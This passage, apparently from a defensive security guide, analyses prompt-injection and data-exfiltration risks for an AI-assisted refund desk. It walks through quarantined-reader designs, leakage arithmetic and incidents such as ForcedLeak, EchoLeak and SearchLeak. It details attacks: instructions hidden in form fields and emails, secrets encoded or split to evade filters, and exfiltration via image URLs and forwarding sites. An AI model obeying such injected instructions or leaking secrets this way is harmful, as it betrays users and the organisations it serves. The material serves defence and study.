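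The remedy in that example is for the software to tag the notes as private. Anything computed from them inherits the tag, and a monitor blocks it from being sent out. But the monitor also blocks the honest reply, because it was computed from the same notes. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, is similar. According to Willison, it turns the user's command into a short program and checks at each step that the data goes only to permitted places.

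### Which values may pass

An acting model that never sees the content can't base a decision on it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned Willison's exception into a general method, in which the model that reads the content may pass the acting model four types of value.

| Type | What it accepts | Why it can't hold a command |
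|---|---|---|
| Whole number | Any integer | A command needs words |
| Decimal | Any number with a fractional part | The same |
| Yes or no | Two values | It does no more than the numbers 0 and 1 |
| Fixed list | One of several phrases | The designer wrote and checked every phrase in advance |

The reader can return several such values together. Most model suppliers offer a feature that forces a reply into a given format, and Jacob and colleagues use it to enforce the types. The reader can also put free text, such as the place of a meeting, into a variable that the acting model passes on without reading, as in Willison's design.

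Lists of values need a maximum length. Thirty numbers between 1 and 26 can encode thirty letters, and a capable model might decode them and follow the resulting instruction. Jacob and colleagues therefore keep lists short. A single whole number of unlimited length has the same weakness, since its digits can also encode letters. Their general rule sets no range for numbers, although the scores in their shopping agent run from 0 to 10. A desk should set a range for every number on its form.

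*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes another design close to this method, a planner named FIDES that keeps risky results in variables and can look inside a variable only through an answer in a restricted format.

### Three agents rebuilt this way

Jacob and colleagues built three agents twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a quarantined reader.

The shopping agent searches a test site with about 1.2 million products for an item that matches a request. Outsiders write the product reviews. In the rebuilt version, the reader gives each review one score for how strongly it supports the product and another for its relevance. The acting model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attacker added a false alert to one review, claiming that the product was illegal and that the agent had to leave the page.

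The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The reader turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots chosen from a fixed set. The attacker, posing as the invitee, asked for the user's whole calendar.

The bug-fixing agent repairs software from a written bug report. The reader passes on the category of the bug, the size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number and line numbers. A planning model that has never seen the report uses these to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report picks one and can return only its number. The attacker added a line to the report telling the agent to create an unrelated file.

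The usefulness figures below come from runs without an attack.

| Agent | Model | Tasks done, ordinary design | Tasks done, restricted values | Attack success rate, ordinary design | Attack success rate, restricted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

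The zeros are stronger evidence than zeros from a filter would be. Each attack used one fixed text, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such tests prove little about a filter. Here a cleverer text would also fail, because a field that accepts only a number cannot carry a sentence.

How much is lost by passing structured fields depends on how much of the task lies in the outsider's words. A meeting request can be reduced to a list of times without losing anything. A category and some line numbers don't capture everything a bug report explains, and the agent solved about a third fewer bugs with them. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing on 52 practice bugs before they settled on those fields. At the desk, structured fields would probably be enough for "send my refund" but would leave out important parts of a long complaint about three deliveries.

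The pattern also held in a test of newer models on web pages. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replaced everything that outsiders had written on a page with labelled blanks. When the acting model needed information about a blank, it sent a question to a quarantined reader and specified the type of answer allowed. None of the attacks in a strengthened public test set succeeded. On ten purpose-built sites, including a customer support site, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed as many tasks with the defence as without it. The typical task cost between 1.05 and 1.84 times as much with the defence.

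On GitLab, a real code-sharing site, the agents failed at open questions such as what new feature a user was asking for. Nikolić and colleagues let the reader answer these in free text if the user approved the text before the acting model saw it. This restored the lost usefulness, but it relies on users not approving anything hostile. Most of a summariser's work is answering open questions like this, and a hostile message at the desk looks much like an honest one.

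### A valid value can be false

A field that accepts only numbers can still receive a wrong number. If a message tells the model to enter 480 when the customer paid 48, the software will accept it. Jacob and colleagues do not defend against this. They define prompt injection as input that makes a model abandon its task, which excludes false information that misleads a model still doing it, and they list manipulation by deception among the limits of their method.

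In the shopping test, the hostile review told the agent to leave the page, which a pair of scores can't express. It did not ask the reader for false scores, and one false score would barely move the median of many reviews anyway. An attacker who wrote most of the reviews could move the median as far as they liked, but the test doesn't measure that.

Nikolić and colleagues examine such attacks, assuming an attacker who can make the reader return any value the type permits. The attacker can change the answer to "Is this issue marked as critical?" from no to yes. When the acting model must choose among several items written by outsiders, the attacker can make a hostile item look like the right one. The researchers suggest asking the question about all the items at once and treating two matches as a sign of tampering. They also give each item to the reader in a separate request, so that a hostile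 item can falsify only the answers about itself.

The desk can copy that last measure by reading each sender's messages in a separate request. In the attack on Gemini's notifications, one hostile message could make the model attribute false statements to another sender, because the model read the whole queue together. Separating messages within one customer's thread is harder, because a text like "Ignore my last text, wrong order number" makes sense only beside the one before it. The reader therefore needs the thread, and an attacker who can forge the customer's number can add messages to it.

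A false value matters less if the attacker could have got the same value by lying. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects invoices, where a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can make that model answer yes, but the attacker gains nothing from this because a forged invoice would have had the same effect.

The desk can use the same reasoning to decide which fields the reader may fill. In a field that records what the sender claims, such as having posted the goods, a hijacked reader can enter only what the attacker could have claimed anyway. But if the reader fills a field that records whether the identity check succeeded, a hijacked reader can make the attacker's claim look like an established fact, so software must fill fields of that kind from the desk's own records.

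### How much a form can leak

Fields restricted to certain values can still leak a secret a little at a time, because the answers that reveal it can all be valid. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of a message that asks a model to answer 0 if the first digit of a secret code is even and 1 if it is odd.

The number of values a field can take limits how much it can leak. Suppose the reader's input contains a secret with N equally likely values, and the attacker sees a field with k possible values. Whatever instructions the hostile message contains, the answer sorts the N secrets into at most k groups. At least one group holds N/k or more secrets, so the attacker can't be sure that one answer will leave fewer than N/k candidates.

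A field with k possible values carries at most log2 k bits, because one bit halves the number of candidates and dividing them by k takes log2 k halvings. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) reaches the same limit from information theory, where the capacity of a noiseless channel is the logarithm of the number of outputs it can produce. The limit for several messages is the limit for one message times the number of messages.

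A six-digit code has 1,000,000 possible values, or about 19.9 bits. A form with three fields that accept 8, 4 and 2 values allows 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 different answers, or 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. The attacker therefore needs at least four messages to be certain of the code (19.9 / 6 ≈ 3.3), but may settle for a guess after fewer. After n messages, where n is less than four, the best possible chance of guessing the code in one try is 64ⁿ / 1,000,000.

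| Messages | Codes the answers can tell apart | Best chance with one guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.0064% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
| 3 | 262,144 | 26% |
| 4 | All 1,000,000 | 100% |

If the desk accepts three tries at the code, the chance after three messages rises to 79%.

One badly chosen field undoes this protection. A refund amount field that accepts whole numbers from 0 to 999,999 has exactly as many values as there are codes, so one message can carry a whole code. Capping the refund at 1,000 pounds leaves 1,001 values, which is still enough to carry the code in two messages.

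*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, tells its quarantined reader to return an explicit failure value if it can't do the task and the format has such a value. Without that option, the reader has to pick something, and the approver can't tell a guess from an answer. But adding "cannot tell" to each of the three fields raises the number of possible answers to 9 × 5 × 3 = 135, or about 7.1 bits, so the attacker needs three messages instead of four.

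*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports the same arithmetic in tests of seven widely used models and three kinds of attack, including the theft of a model's hidden instructions. The number of queries an attack needs is inversely proportional to the bits each reply leaks. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning, or the probabilities behind its choice of words, added about half a bit of leakage per query and cut the typical number of queries for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. The attackers in these tests read ordinary replies, not forms, but the desk should still discard any reasoning the reader produces alongside its fields.

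The limit matters only if the reader has the secret in its input and the attacker can see the fields. The desk has already taken the code out of the case, so no number of fields can reveal it. Jacob and colleagues don't restrict what the acting model sends the reader, because a hijacked reader can't act. That reasoning is sound for protection against commands but less sound for secrets, because anything sent to the reader can come back encoded in the fields.

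It is easy to misjudge whether the attacker can see the fields. The note itself stays on the approver's screen, but suppose the automatic acknowledgement has eight versions, one for each type of request. Each reply then gives the attacker 3 bits, enough to collect a one-time code in seven messages, though the code may expire first. A 16-digit card number holds about 53 bits but stays the same for years, so at 6 bits a message the attacker could collect it in nine messages over nine weeks.

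### ForcedLeak: a form with one long field

A form limits an attacker only if every field on it is restricted. Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with customer records, and a feature called Web-to-Lead, a public web form where anyone can register interest in a company's products. On 28 July 2025 the security company Noma Security told Salesforce that it could steal customer data through the form. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security forum repost of Noma's account. Noma judged the name, company and email fields too short for an injection, since they take only 40 or 80 characters each. It used the Description field, which takes 42,000.

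Noma first asked the agent an off-topic question about mixing colours, and the agent answered it, so nothing confined the agent to sales work. The attack then took five steps:

1. The attacker sent in the form with instructions in the Description field.
2. An employee asked Agentforce to look at the new entry and answer its questions, which is a normal request.
3. The agent followed the employee's request and the attacker's instructions together.
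4. It looked up the email addresses of other people in the customer database.
5. It added an image to its reply, with the addresses written into the image's web address, and loading the image delivered them to the attacker's server.

Salesforce restricted which sites a page could load images from, but the registration for one permitted domain had lapsed, and Noma bought the domain for five dollars.

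The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and, from 8 September, stopped its agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. In a statement that Martin (2025) prints in full in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, the company called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". It would not tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had used the flaw to steal data. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

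These repairs blocked the route for sending data out but left the long field in place. Noma advised customers to check what strangers enter in such fields and to search existing entries for suspicious instructions. Within a year, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), the company Capsule Security found flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let attackers steal corporate data through public forms, and both makers issued patches.

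Short text fields can still carry an attack, even though Noma rejected them. Noma wanted room for several steps, including a database search and an image. The attack on the desk's refund needs little more than a short sentence, which fits in eighty characters. The contact-name attack on OpenClaw also worked through a field that most people would consider harmless. If customers had picked a reason from a menu instead, Noma would have had nowhere to write its instructions.

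### The desk's form, field by field

At the desk, ordinary software can replace the acting model. A quarantined reader receives the sender's messages but nothing from the customer's record, and fills in five fields. The software fills in the rest from its own records and presents everything to the approver.

| Field | Filled in by | Possible values | What the choice loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Reader | Refund, new address, new phone number, delivery question, complaint, several, other, cannot tell | The order of importance when a customer wants several things |
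| Reason for the refund | Reader | Damaged, wrong item, never arrived, changed mind, charged twice, other, not stated, cannot tell | Any detail, such as a kettle that works but leaks |
| Extent of the refund | Reader | Whole order, part of it, not stated | The sum the customer has in mind |
| Customer says the goods are on their way back | Reader | Yes, no, not mentioned | The carrier, the date, and how sure the customer sounds |
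| A person should read the message first | Reader | Yes, no | The reason |
| Order | Software, by pattern | An order that belongs to this customer, or none | Orders that the customer mistyped or only described |
| Amount paid | Software, from the order | The recorded price | Nothing for a full refund; staff work out partial ones |
| Identity check | Software | Code not sent, sent, repeated correctly | Checks that a colleague made by other means and never recorded |
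| Goods received | Software, from the warehouse | Yes, no | Parcels that have arrived but that nobody has scanned |
| Original messages | Software | The full text, which opens on request | The approver's time |

The reader has no amount field, because the order already contains the price and an unrestricted number can carry more information than any other field on a form. To fill in the order number, software picks out anything in the message in the right format and keeps it only if it matches one of the customer's orders, so a six-digit login code in the same message won't end up in the field. Jacob and colleagues similarly let the reader choose a file by its number in a list and had software look up the name.

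The form has no field for urgency because any sender can sound urgent, and the field would mostly benefit those who know it exists. A customer in real distress has to use the same field as anyone else who wants to speak to a person.

There is no comments box either, although staff will ask for one as soon as a message doesn't fit the fields well. A comments box would let a hijacked reader model write free text again, and that text would appear under the desk's own heading. The approver can instead open the original messages and see whose words they are.

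The five fields that the reader fills allow 8 × 8 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,152 different answers, a little over 10 bits, so even this restrictive form could pass on a six-digit code in two messages. The desk is protected because the reader never has the code. The desk still has to redact the thread before the reader sees it, in case the customer has pasted in another code, and it should send every customer the same acknowledgement, whatever the type of request.

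If the message in the refund attack takes over the reader completely, the reader can mark the request as a refund for the whole order, with the goods on their way back. But the software's fields still show that nobody has repeated the code and that the warehouse has received nothing. If the software also blocks payment until the code matches, the approver can't pay by mistake. The injection gets the attacker no more than a lie in an ordinary text would have.

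The form works less well than a written summary for the honest customer who wrote "Ignore my last text, wrong order number. It's the kettle". The software finds only the wrong number in the thread, and if that number belongs to another of the customer's orders, the form shows the wrong purchase. A good reader would flag the thread for a person, and the approver would open it and see the mention of the kettle. Before adopting the form, the desk can run it on a few hundred old messages and count how many need a person to read them. If staff have to open half of them, the form saves little time.

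Customers on the website could fill in part of the form by choosing an order and a reason from menus, so no model would have to read anything for simple requests. People who text or call can't do that as easily, so their texts and calls would still go through the reader.

An attacker who hijacks the reader can also easily set the field that requests human review to yes, which shows the approver the full message, persuasive wording included. The approver then reads it as a stranger's text, beside fields that the stranger could not fill in.

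## Redacting the output and limiting where it can go

A desk that uses a form still sends out acknowledgements, alerts and payments, and many organisations will keep a written note because a form loses too much information. After the model has written something, output redaction can remove secrets from the text, and a destination allow-list can limit where the text is sent, whatever it contains. Attackers get past redaction by disguising the secret, and past an allow-list by finding a permitted destination that passes data on.

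### Searching the output for known secrets

The desk's software can search a finished note for the code it sent, just as it searches incoming messages. This is easier than finding suspected instructions, because an attacker can word an instruction in countless ways but there is only one code to find.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 study by the testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, compared this kind of search with defences that act earlier. The team put three secrets into the standing instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking program that used the same model then sent it ten messages a round, rewriting the ones that had worked best and adding new approaches. A defence counted as broken if a reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for leakage, roughly the score for revealing all three secrets.

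The nine configurations were a chatbot with no defence, the six single defences below, all six combined, and the combination without its output filter.

| Single defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages (fixed patterns and a classifier) | 39 |
| Rules against revealing the secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the attacker's text | 84 |
| A stated order of priority between instructions | 247 |
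| Rules before and after the attacker's text | 277 |
| Output filter | Never, in 500 rounds |

The filter on incoming messages broke first, although it doesn't rely on the chatbot to protect itself. The next four defences to break do rely on the chatbot for protection, and they failed suddenly after many rounds in which almost nothing leaked. With rules placed before and after the text, the chatbot had leaked only fragments of its instructions after 25 rounds, in 0.4% of attacks. A short test would have passed this defence, which later failed completely. One successful attack asked the chatbot to use the secrets instead of stating them, for example in a program that needed the real values for a check.

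The output filter blocked any reply that contained a piece of the standing instructions. The team tested it alone and in combination with the other defences, running each setup three times for 500 rounds, and counted no leaks. They report 15,000 attacks in total, though six runs of 5,000 make 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.1, and a single secret scores 0.3, so the other defences still stopped any whole secret from leaking.

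The perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring could detect hardly any leaks that the filter had not already stopped. The filter blocked literal pieces of the instructions, and the scoring counted only literal secrets, the chatbot's name and runs of at least seven words from the instructions. If the chatbot had spelled a secret backwards, the filter would have passed it and the scoring would have recorded no leak. The team acknowledges that both miss encoded and paraphrased leaks. Swept AI also has an interest in the result, because the paper advises organisations to keep sensitive systems away from the public until tools like Swept AI's have verified their defences. The attacker also chatted with the model directly, whereas the desk's attacker has to work through a message that the model is summarising.

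Wider testing supports the finding that models can't guard their own secrets. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) attacked 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many makers' models. Each model's standing instructions contained a random 16-character string and forbade revealing it, even through translation, riddles or games. An AI agent steered by a human researcher extracted the string from 296 of them. Counting four models released later, 300 attacks succeeded, and 170 of those involved switching to another language, most often French.

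Serpa and colleagues counted only exact copies of the string, so a literal search of the output would have stopped every leak they counted. They recommend such checks, as well as keeping secrets out of the instructions. An attacker blocked by this check would then ask for the string in another form.

### Secrets in disguise

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested an agent that summarises a web page while holding a canary secret, a made-up value planted so that any leak is recognisable. The agent could send data to a web address, but its instructions allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted site. They counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked the secret when it read the hostile version of a page but not when it read the clean version.

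When the page asked for the secret openly, in ten different ways, gpt-4o leaked it in none of 200 trials. The researchers then made the leak look like a routine part of the task. Some versions presented the secret as a checksum to add to the summary or a value that the site's settings required, and others gave the receiving site a name similar to the trusted one. Averaged over eight pages, seven of them reworded, gpt-4o leaked the secret 40% of the time, but the rate depended heavily on the exact wording, and two of the wordings worked every time.

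GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better on these particular pages. Ye and colleagues found that a model obeys text that sounds like its user, and here the model similarly obeyed text that sounded like part of its task. The reworded pages succeeded 31.9% of the time with the confidentiality rule in the agent's instructions and 38.1% without it, so removing the rule made little difference.

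Rahman and Kim then put a guard between the agent and the network to block any request that carried the secret to an untrusted site. One version searched for the exact string, and a second did so after removing separators and reversing the common encodings. The hostile pages now requested the secret in various forms, with 20 trials for each form.

| Form of the secret | No guard | Guard that matches the exact string | Guard that decodes first |
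|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between the characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between the characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places in the alphabet) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Over the first six rows, the exact-match guard cut the average leak rate only from 56.7% to 50%. The decoding guard stopped all six because the researchers wrote it to handle those forms. They deliberately left out ROT13, which got through every time. Two other encodings the guard didn't cover produced no leaks, one because gpt-4o couldn't write it correctly and the other because the model didn't follow the instruction to use it.

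A search can find a six-digit code more easily than this canary, which was mostly letters. ROT13 leaves digits alone, so the desk's search would still find the code. But an attacker could ask for the digits in reverse, or each raised by one, or as the number of words in six successive sentences. The desk can add a check for reversed digits, and perhaps for the nine ways of shifting all the digits by the same amount, but it can't write one for every rule an attacker might invent.

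Other studies describe more ways to disguise leaked information. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) finds that models that refuse to reveal their instructions when asked directly may reveal them when asked to put them in a data format, a log or a configuration file. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that a scanner for known secrets will pass a text that encodes a key in the spaces between its words. A person reading that text on a screen would see ordinary sentences.

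An attacker can also have the secret sent in pieces. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that automatically loaded web page previews and ran on a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. When the hostile page's instructions were to send the secret in one request, the first outgoing request contained secret data in 96.7% of runs. When they were to send it as four pieces in four requests, that figure fell to 26.3%. Splitting the secret also made the attack less reliable, because the small model often failed to keep track of the pieces. In runs without redirects, the share that leaked any data fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on where the instruction was on the page.

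Searching for pieces of the code causes false alarms. A six-digit code contains four runs of three digits, so a random three-digit number has a 4 in 1,000 chance of matching one of them. A note that mentions ten such numbers, such as prices and house numbers, would trigger the search about 4% of the time. With runs of two digits, the chance of a match is 5 in 100 for each two-digit number, and a note with ten of them would trigger the search 40% of the time.

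### Measures that ignore the wording

Rahman and Kim compared several other ways of stopping the reworded pages. The simplest was to ask a second model, gpt-4o-mini, only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or send a secret. It flagged the hostile pages in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The researchers call this an upper bound because their question named the behaviours that the attacks used and they did not try to hide an attack from the detector. The result is consistent with *BrowseSafe++*, which found that models often recognise an injection when asked only to detect it, but then follow the same injection during a task.

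A broader rule in the agent's own instructions also seemed to work. When the instructions banned passing on the secret "in any form", gpt-4o leaked it in none of 120 trials. When the researchers deleted that phrase but kept the list of specific behaviours, the leak rate rose to 48.8%. The zero leak rate is probably due in large part to the fixed set of pages, because the models that Serpa and colleagues attacked had a similarly broad rule and most of them failed against an attacker who could adapt.

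The last comparison used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One design gave the model the web page through a separate input channel for outside data. Another used SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions in that channel. The planner and reader split, in which only the planner holds the secret, is a simple form of the quarantined reader.

| Defence | Leaks, reworded pages | Leaks, unfamiliar encodings |
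|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0% |
| Separate channel for the page | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% | 0% |
| Planner and reader split | 0% | 0% |

The same test could give results 13 percentage points apart on different days, so the order of the three upper rows means little and doesn't show that a separate channel does harm. The important result is that all three leak often. SecAlign stopped an ordinary injection, a command to ignore earlier instructions, in all 20 trials, so the researchers had set it up properly. It had learned to resist injections that are worded as commands.

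The two bottom rows are zero by construction, as Rahman and Kim say. This comparison defines a leak as the secret reaching an untrusted site, and the allow-list refuses every request to an untrusted site, however the secret is worded, encoded or split. In the split design, the hostile page reaches only the reader, which doesn't have the secret. The exact-match guard's 0% on the plain secret is also true by definition, but an attacker can evade the guard by changing the secret's form.

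Both designs make the system less useful. The allow-list blocks every legitimate request to a site that isn't on it, which would cripple an assistant that browses the web but barely affect a desk that only sends things to a few places. The split produced a usable summary on nine of ten clean pages, which is close to the best case because the planner never needed the page's content. The loss of usefulness was much greater for Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, which did depend on the outsider's text.

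An allow-list also works when the model fully follows the attacker's instructions. In a test by Lan and colleagues, with 30 runs for each defence, 66.7% of attacks succeeded with a warning in the instructions, 100% with markers around the page, and 56.7% with both. With an allow-list, the agent tried to send the secret in every run, and the software blocked every request. The attacker's address was clearly outside the list, though, so the test didn't cover the harder case of a permitted site that forwards data.

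In the same experiment, the agent sent secret data to the attacker in 88% of all 480 runs. In 95% of those cases, the reply to the user was harmless because the data had left through a web request. Checking only the summary can therefore miss a leak. If the desk gave its summariser a tool for looking up parcels, for example, a search of the finished note would miss a code that the model had put into the lookup.

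According to *Environment Steering* (2026), which describes rules for the data that an agent may send, an allow-list is enough only when the trusted task names the destination. If the user asks the agent to email a particular colleague, software can restrict the agent to that address, and preventing theft by outsiders no longer depends on what the email contains. If the agent has to read the destination somewhere, such as the account number on a bill, the rule should accept only the number on that bill and check the bill for injected instructions. This protection is weaker, because an attacker who can forge the bill chooses the account.

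### EchoLeak and SearchLeak: permitted sites that passed data on

Web products usually apply an allow-list through a content security policy, a set of rules telling the browser which sites a page may load images and other material from. Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a policy, but attackers could get round it at least twice.

The security company Aim Labs found the first case and named it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the company's own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the steps from published material, without repeating the attack:

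1. The attacker emailed an employee. The instructions read like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection missed them. They also told the assistant not to mention the email.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search put the attacker's email into the same input as internal files.
3. Copilot wrote a reply containing an image, with internal data in the image's web address. Microsoft's software removed ordinary links to outside sites from replies, but it didn't recognise another way of writing them, in which the address stands apart from the text like a footnote.
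4. The employee's screen loaded the image without a click. The image's address pointed to a Microsoft Teams service on the permitted list. That service fetches other web addresses to make previews, so it fetched the attacker's address, with the data in it.

Aim Labs reported the fault early in 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its servers in May. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral recommend limiting the output to a small set of safe formatting options and removing images, among many other measures, but they tested none of them.

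The link filter had the same weakness as the exact-match guard, because it recognised one way of writing a link and the attacker used another. The allow-list worked as configured, and the browser contacted only Microsoft. The attack still succeeded because the list did not control what Microsoft's own service did next.

The second case worked almost the same way a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search in which the instructions came through a link instead of a message that the assistant was summarising. The link went to a genuine Microsoft address with instructions in its search field. When the victim clicked it, Copilot treated the instructions as the user's own request, searched the mailbox, and wrote an image tag with an email's subject line in the image's address.

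Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such tags into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished the reply. The browser displayed the reply as Copilot wrote it, so it requested the image before the safeguard started. The request went to Bing, which was on the permitted list, and Bing's image search servers then fetched the attacker's address.

In Varonis's example, the email's subject line contained a login code, which ended up in the attacker's server log. Many services put login codes in the subject line, so a thief who can read only subject lines can still get into accounts. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned the fault a tracking number on 4 June and rated it critical. Microsoft has since patched it.

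The attack that loaded a font from the attacker's server came between these two and targeted the same assistant. All three put stolen text into a web address that the user's screen requested automatically, each through a different gap. A product that shows pictures, fonts and previews has many such gaps, and its makers have to find all of them.

Varonis concludes that software has to clean each piece of the model's output when displaying it, because cleaning the finished reply is too late. It also advises anyone who keeps an allow-list to look for permitted sites that will fetch an address supplied by a stranger. After ForcedLeak, they should look for expired domains as well.

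### Checking the whole address

An assistant that browses the web can't work with a short list of sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company didn't rely on a list of reputable sites either. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. A strict list also produces constant warnings, which people learn to click through.

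OpenAI checks the complete address instead. A separate program crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded exactly that address. An address with a user's login code at the end will almost never have been recorded, because nobody will have published it. If an address hasn't been recorded, ChatGPT either looks for another source or shows the user a warning. In a related account of its defences, OpenAI says that the software either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

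The method protects only against leaks through the address, and OpenAI notes that a page which passes the check can still mislead the reader. An attacker could also, in principle, publish ten harmless pages, one for each digit, and wait until the crawler has recorded them. A hijacked assistant could then reveal a six-digit code by opening the pages that match its digits in order, using only public addresses. Limiting the number of automatic requests would make this harder.

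Asking the user to confirm has the weakness OpenAI itself describes and would be a poor choice for the desk. An approver who handles hundreds of notes a day would soon confirm the warnings without reading them. The desk doesn't need to open web pages to judge a refund, so it can do without the whole mechanism.

### What the account-change desk lets out

The desk sends out few kinds of thing, and its software can fix the destination of each one before any message arrives.

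| What leaves the summariser or the desk | Where it may go | What it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| The note | The approvers' queue | Plain text, after a search for codes |
| The one-time code | The phone number on record | A fixed sentence and the code |
| The acknowledgement | The sender | One fixed sentence, the same for everyone |
| The refund | The card that paid for the order | No more than the recorded price |
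| Calls and emails from staff | The number and address on record | Whatever the member of staff decides |

The note is plain text, with no links, images or formatting. The screen should display everything in it as literal characters, so that an image tag appears as text and the browser requests nothing. This is safer than deleting links that match a pattern, which was Microsoft's mistake with EchoLeak. The software should also search the complete note before showing any of it, which avoids the timing fault in SearchLeak. Approvers read notes from a queue, so they don't need to see the words appear one by one.

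Many programs turn anything in plain text that looks like a web address into a link, and some chat services also fetch the link to make a preview. Fetching a preview sends the same kind of request as a click, so a link can leak data without anyone clicking it. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* quotes Slack's documentation, according to which Slack by default fetches every link in a message to make a preview, including links posted by apps. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* showed that the agent OpenClaw, at its default settings on Telegram, leaked data as soon as it sent a message containing a hostile link.

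A desk that posts its notes in a workspace chat would therefore give the attacker a way to get data out. Developers can switch off link previews for each message their app posts to Slack (Willison, 2024), and OpenClaw has a similar setting for Telegram. It is better to remove web addresses from the notes altogether and post only a case number in the chat. A customer who sends a link to a photo of a broken kettle is slightly worse off, but the approver can still find the link in the original message.

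No automatic reply may draw on the note. The desk can send its one fixed sentence when the message arrives, before the model starts. The model then can't affect the reply's wording, its timing or whether it is sent. This matters because even a blocked note can reveal information. In the Swept AI study, attackers learned about the secrets by watching how the chatbot's refusals changed.

The search for the code could help an attacker in the same way, even though the model never has the code. Suppose a hostile message makes the model copy a long list of numbers into the note, and the software holds back any note that matches. If the sender can tell that the note was held back, perhaps because the desk replies that it couldn't process the message, they learn that the code is on the list. With a search for whole codes, a list of 500 numbers has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of a match. With a search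 for three-digit pieces, a list of about 160 pieces has an even chance, and each answer gives the sender up to one bit of information about the code. Twenty well-chosen messages could then be enough to work out the code, if it stayed valid that long. The result of the search should go to staff and never affect what the sender sees.

Once the code is removed from the model's input, a match in the note should be very rare, so the search is useful as an alarm. A match could mean that the input redaction missed a code the customer typed, or that someone added a field to the case that nobody checked. Staff should look at the raw input before the next note goes out. The software also has to search the note before saving it to any log, because redacting the note on the screen is little use if other programs can read an unredacted copy.

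Searching the output for secrets does not stop the refund attack, but fixing where refunds can go helps a great deal. If the payment software can refund only the card that paid for the order, the money goes to the real customer even if a false note deceives the approver. *Environment Steering* treats payments like emails, because a hijacked agent can pay an attacker as easily as write to one.

Some honest customers will have closed the card they paid with, and staff need another way to refund them. Attackers will target that exception next. Adding a new card, phone number or address effectively adds an entry to the allow-list, so each needs the strongest check the desk has. For a new phone number, the desk can keep sending the code to the old number, and also delay refunds and further changes for a few days while an email notice reaches the customer.

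The last row of the table concerns leaks through staff. A plain-text note can still contain a phone number and a sentence saying that the customer has lost their usual phone and would like a call. Filters will not block this. If a member of staff rings the number and reads out the details on file to confirm them, the attacker gets the data without any software sending it. Staff should dial only the number on record, and the calling software can enforce this by not letting them enter another.

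## Giving the approver a summary that can be checked

Plain text and a short list of destinations stop the note from leaking data, but they don't make it true. A false note can still lead the approver to grant a refund that the real customer never asked for.

### Hidden text in an email

In August 2026 Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, measured how completely a hidden instruction could change a summary. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a small program that joined the headers and body of an email about an invoice into one text and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a one-line prompt to summarise it. Gibney made a second copy of the email with an extra passage in zero-size white type, so the recipient saw 537 characters and the model received 1,009. The passage gave a different amount and date, falsely called the visible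 text an outdated draft, and told the model to mention neither the draft nor the passage.

Gibney decided what to count before starting, then ran each version ten times.

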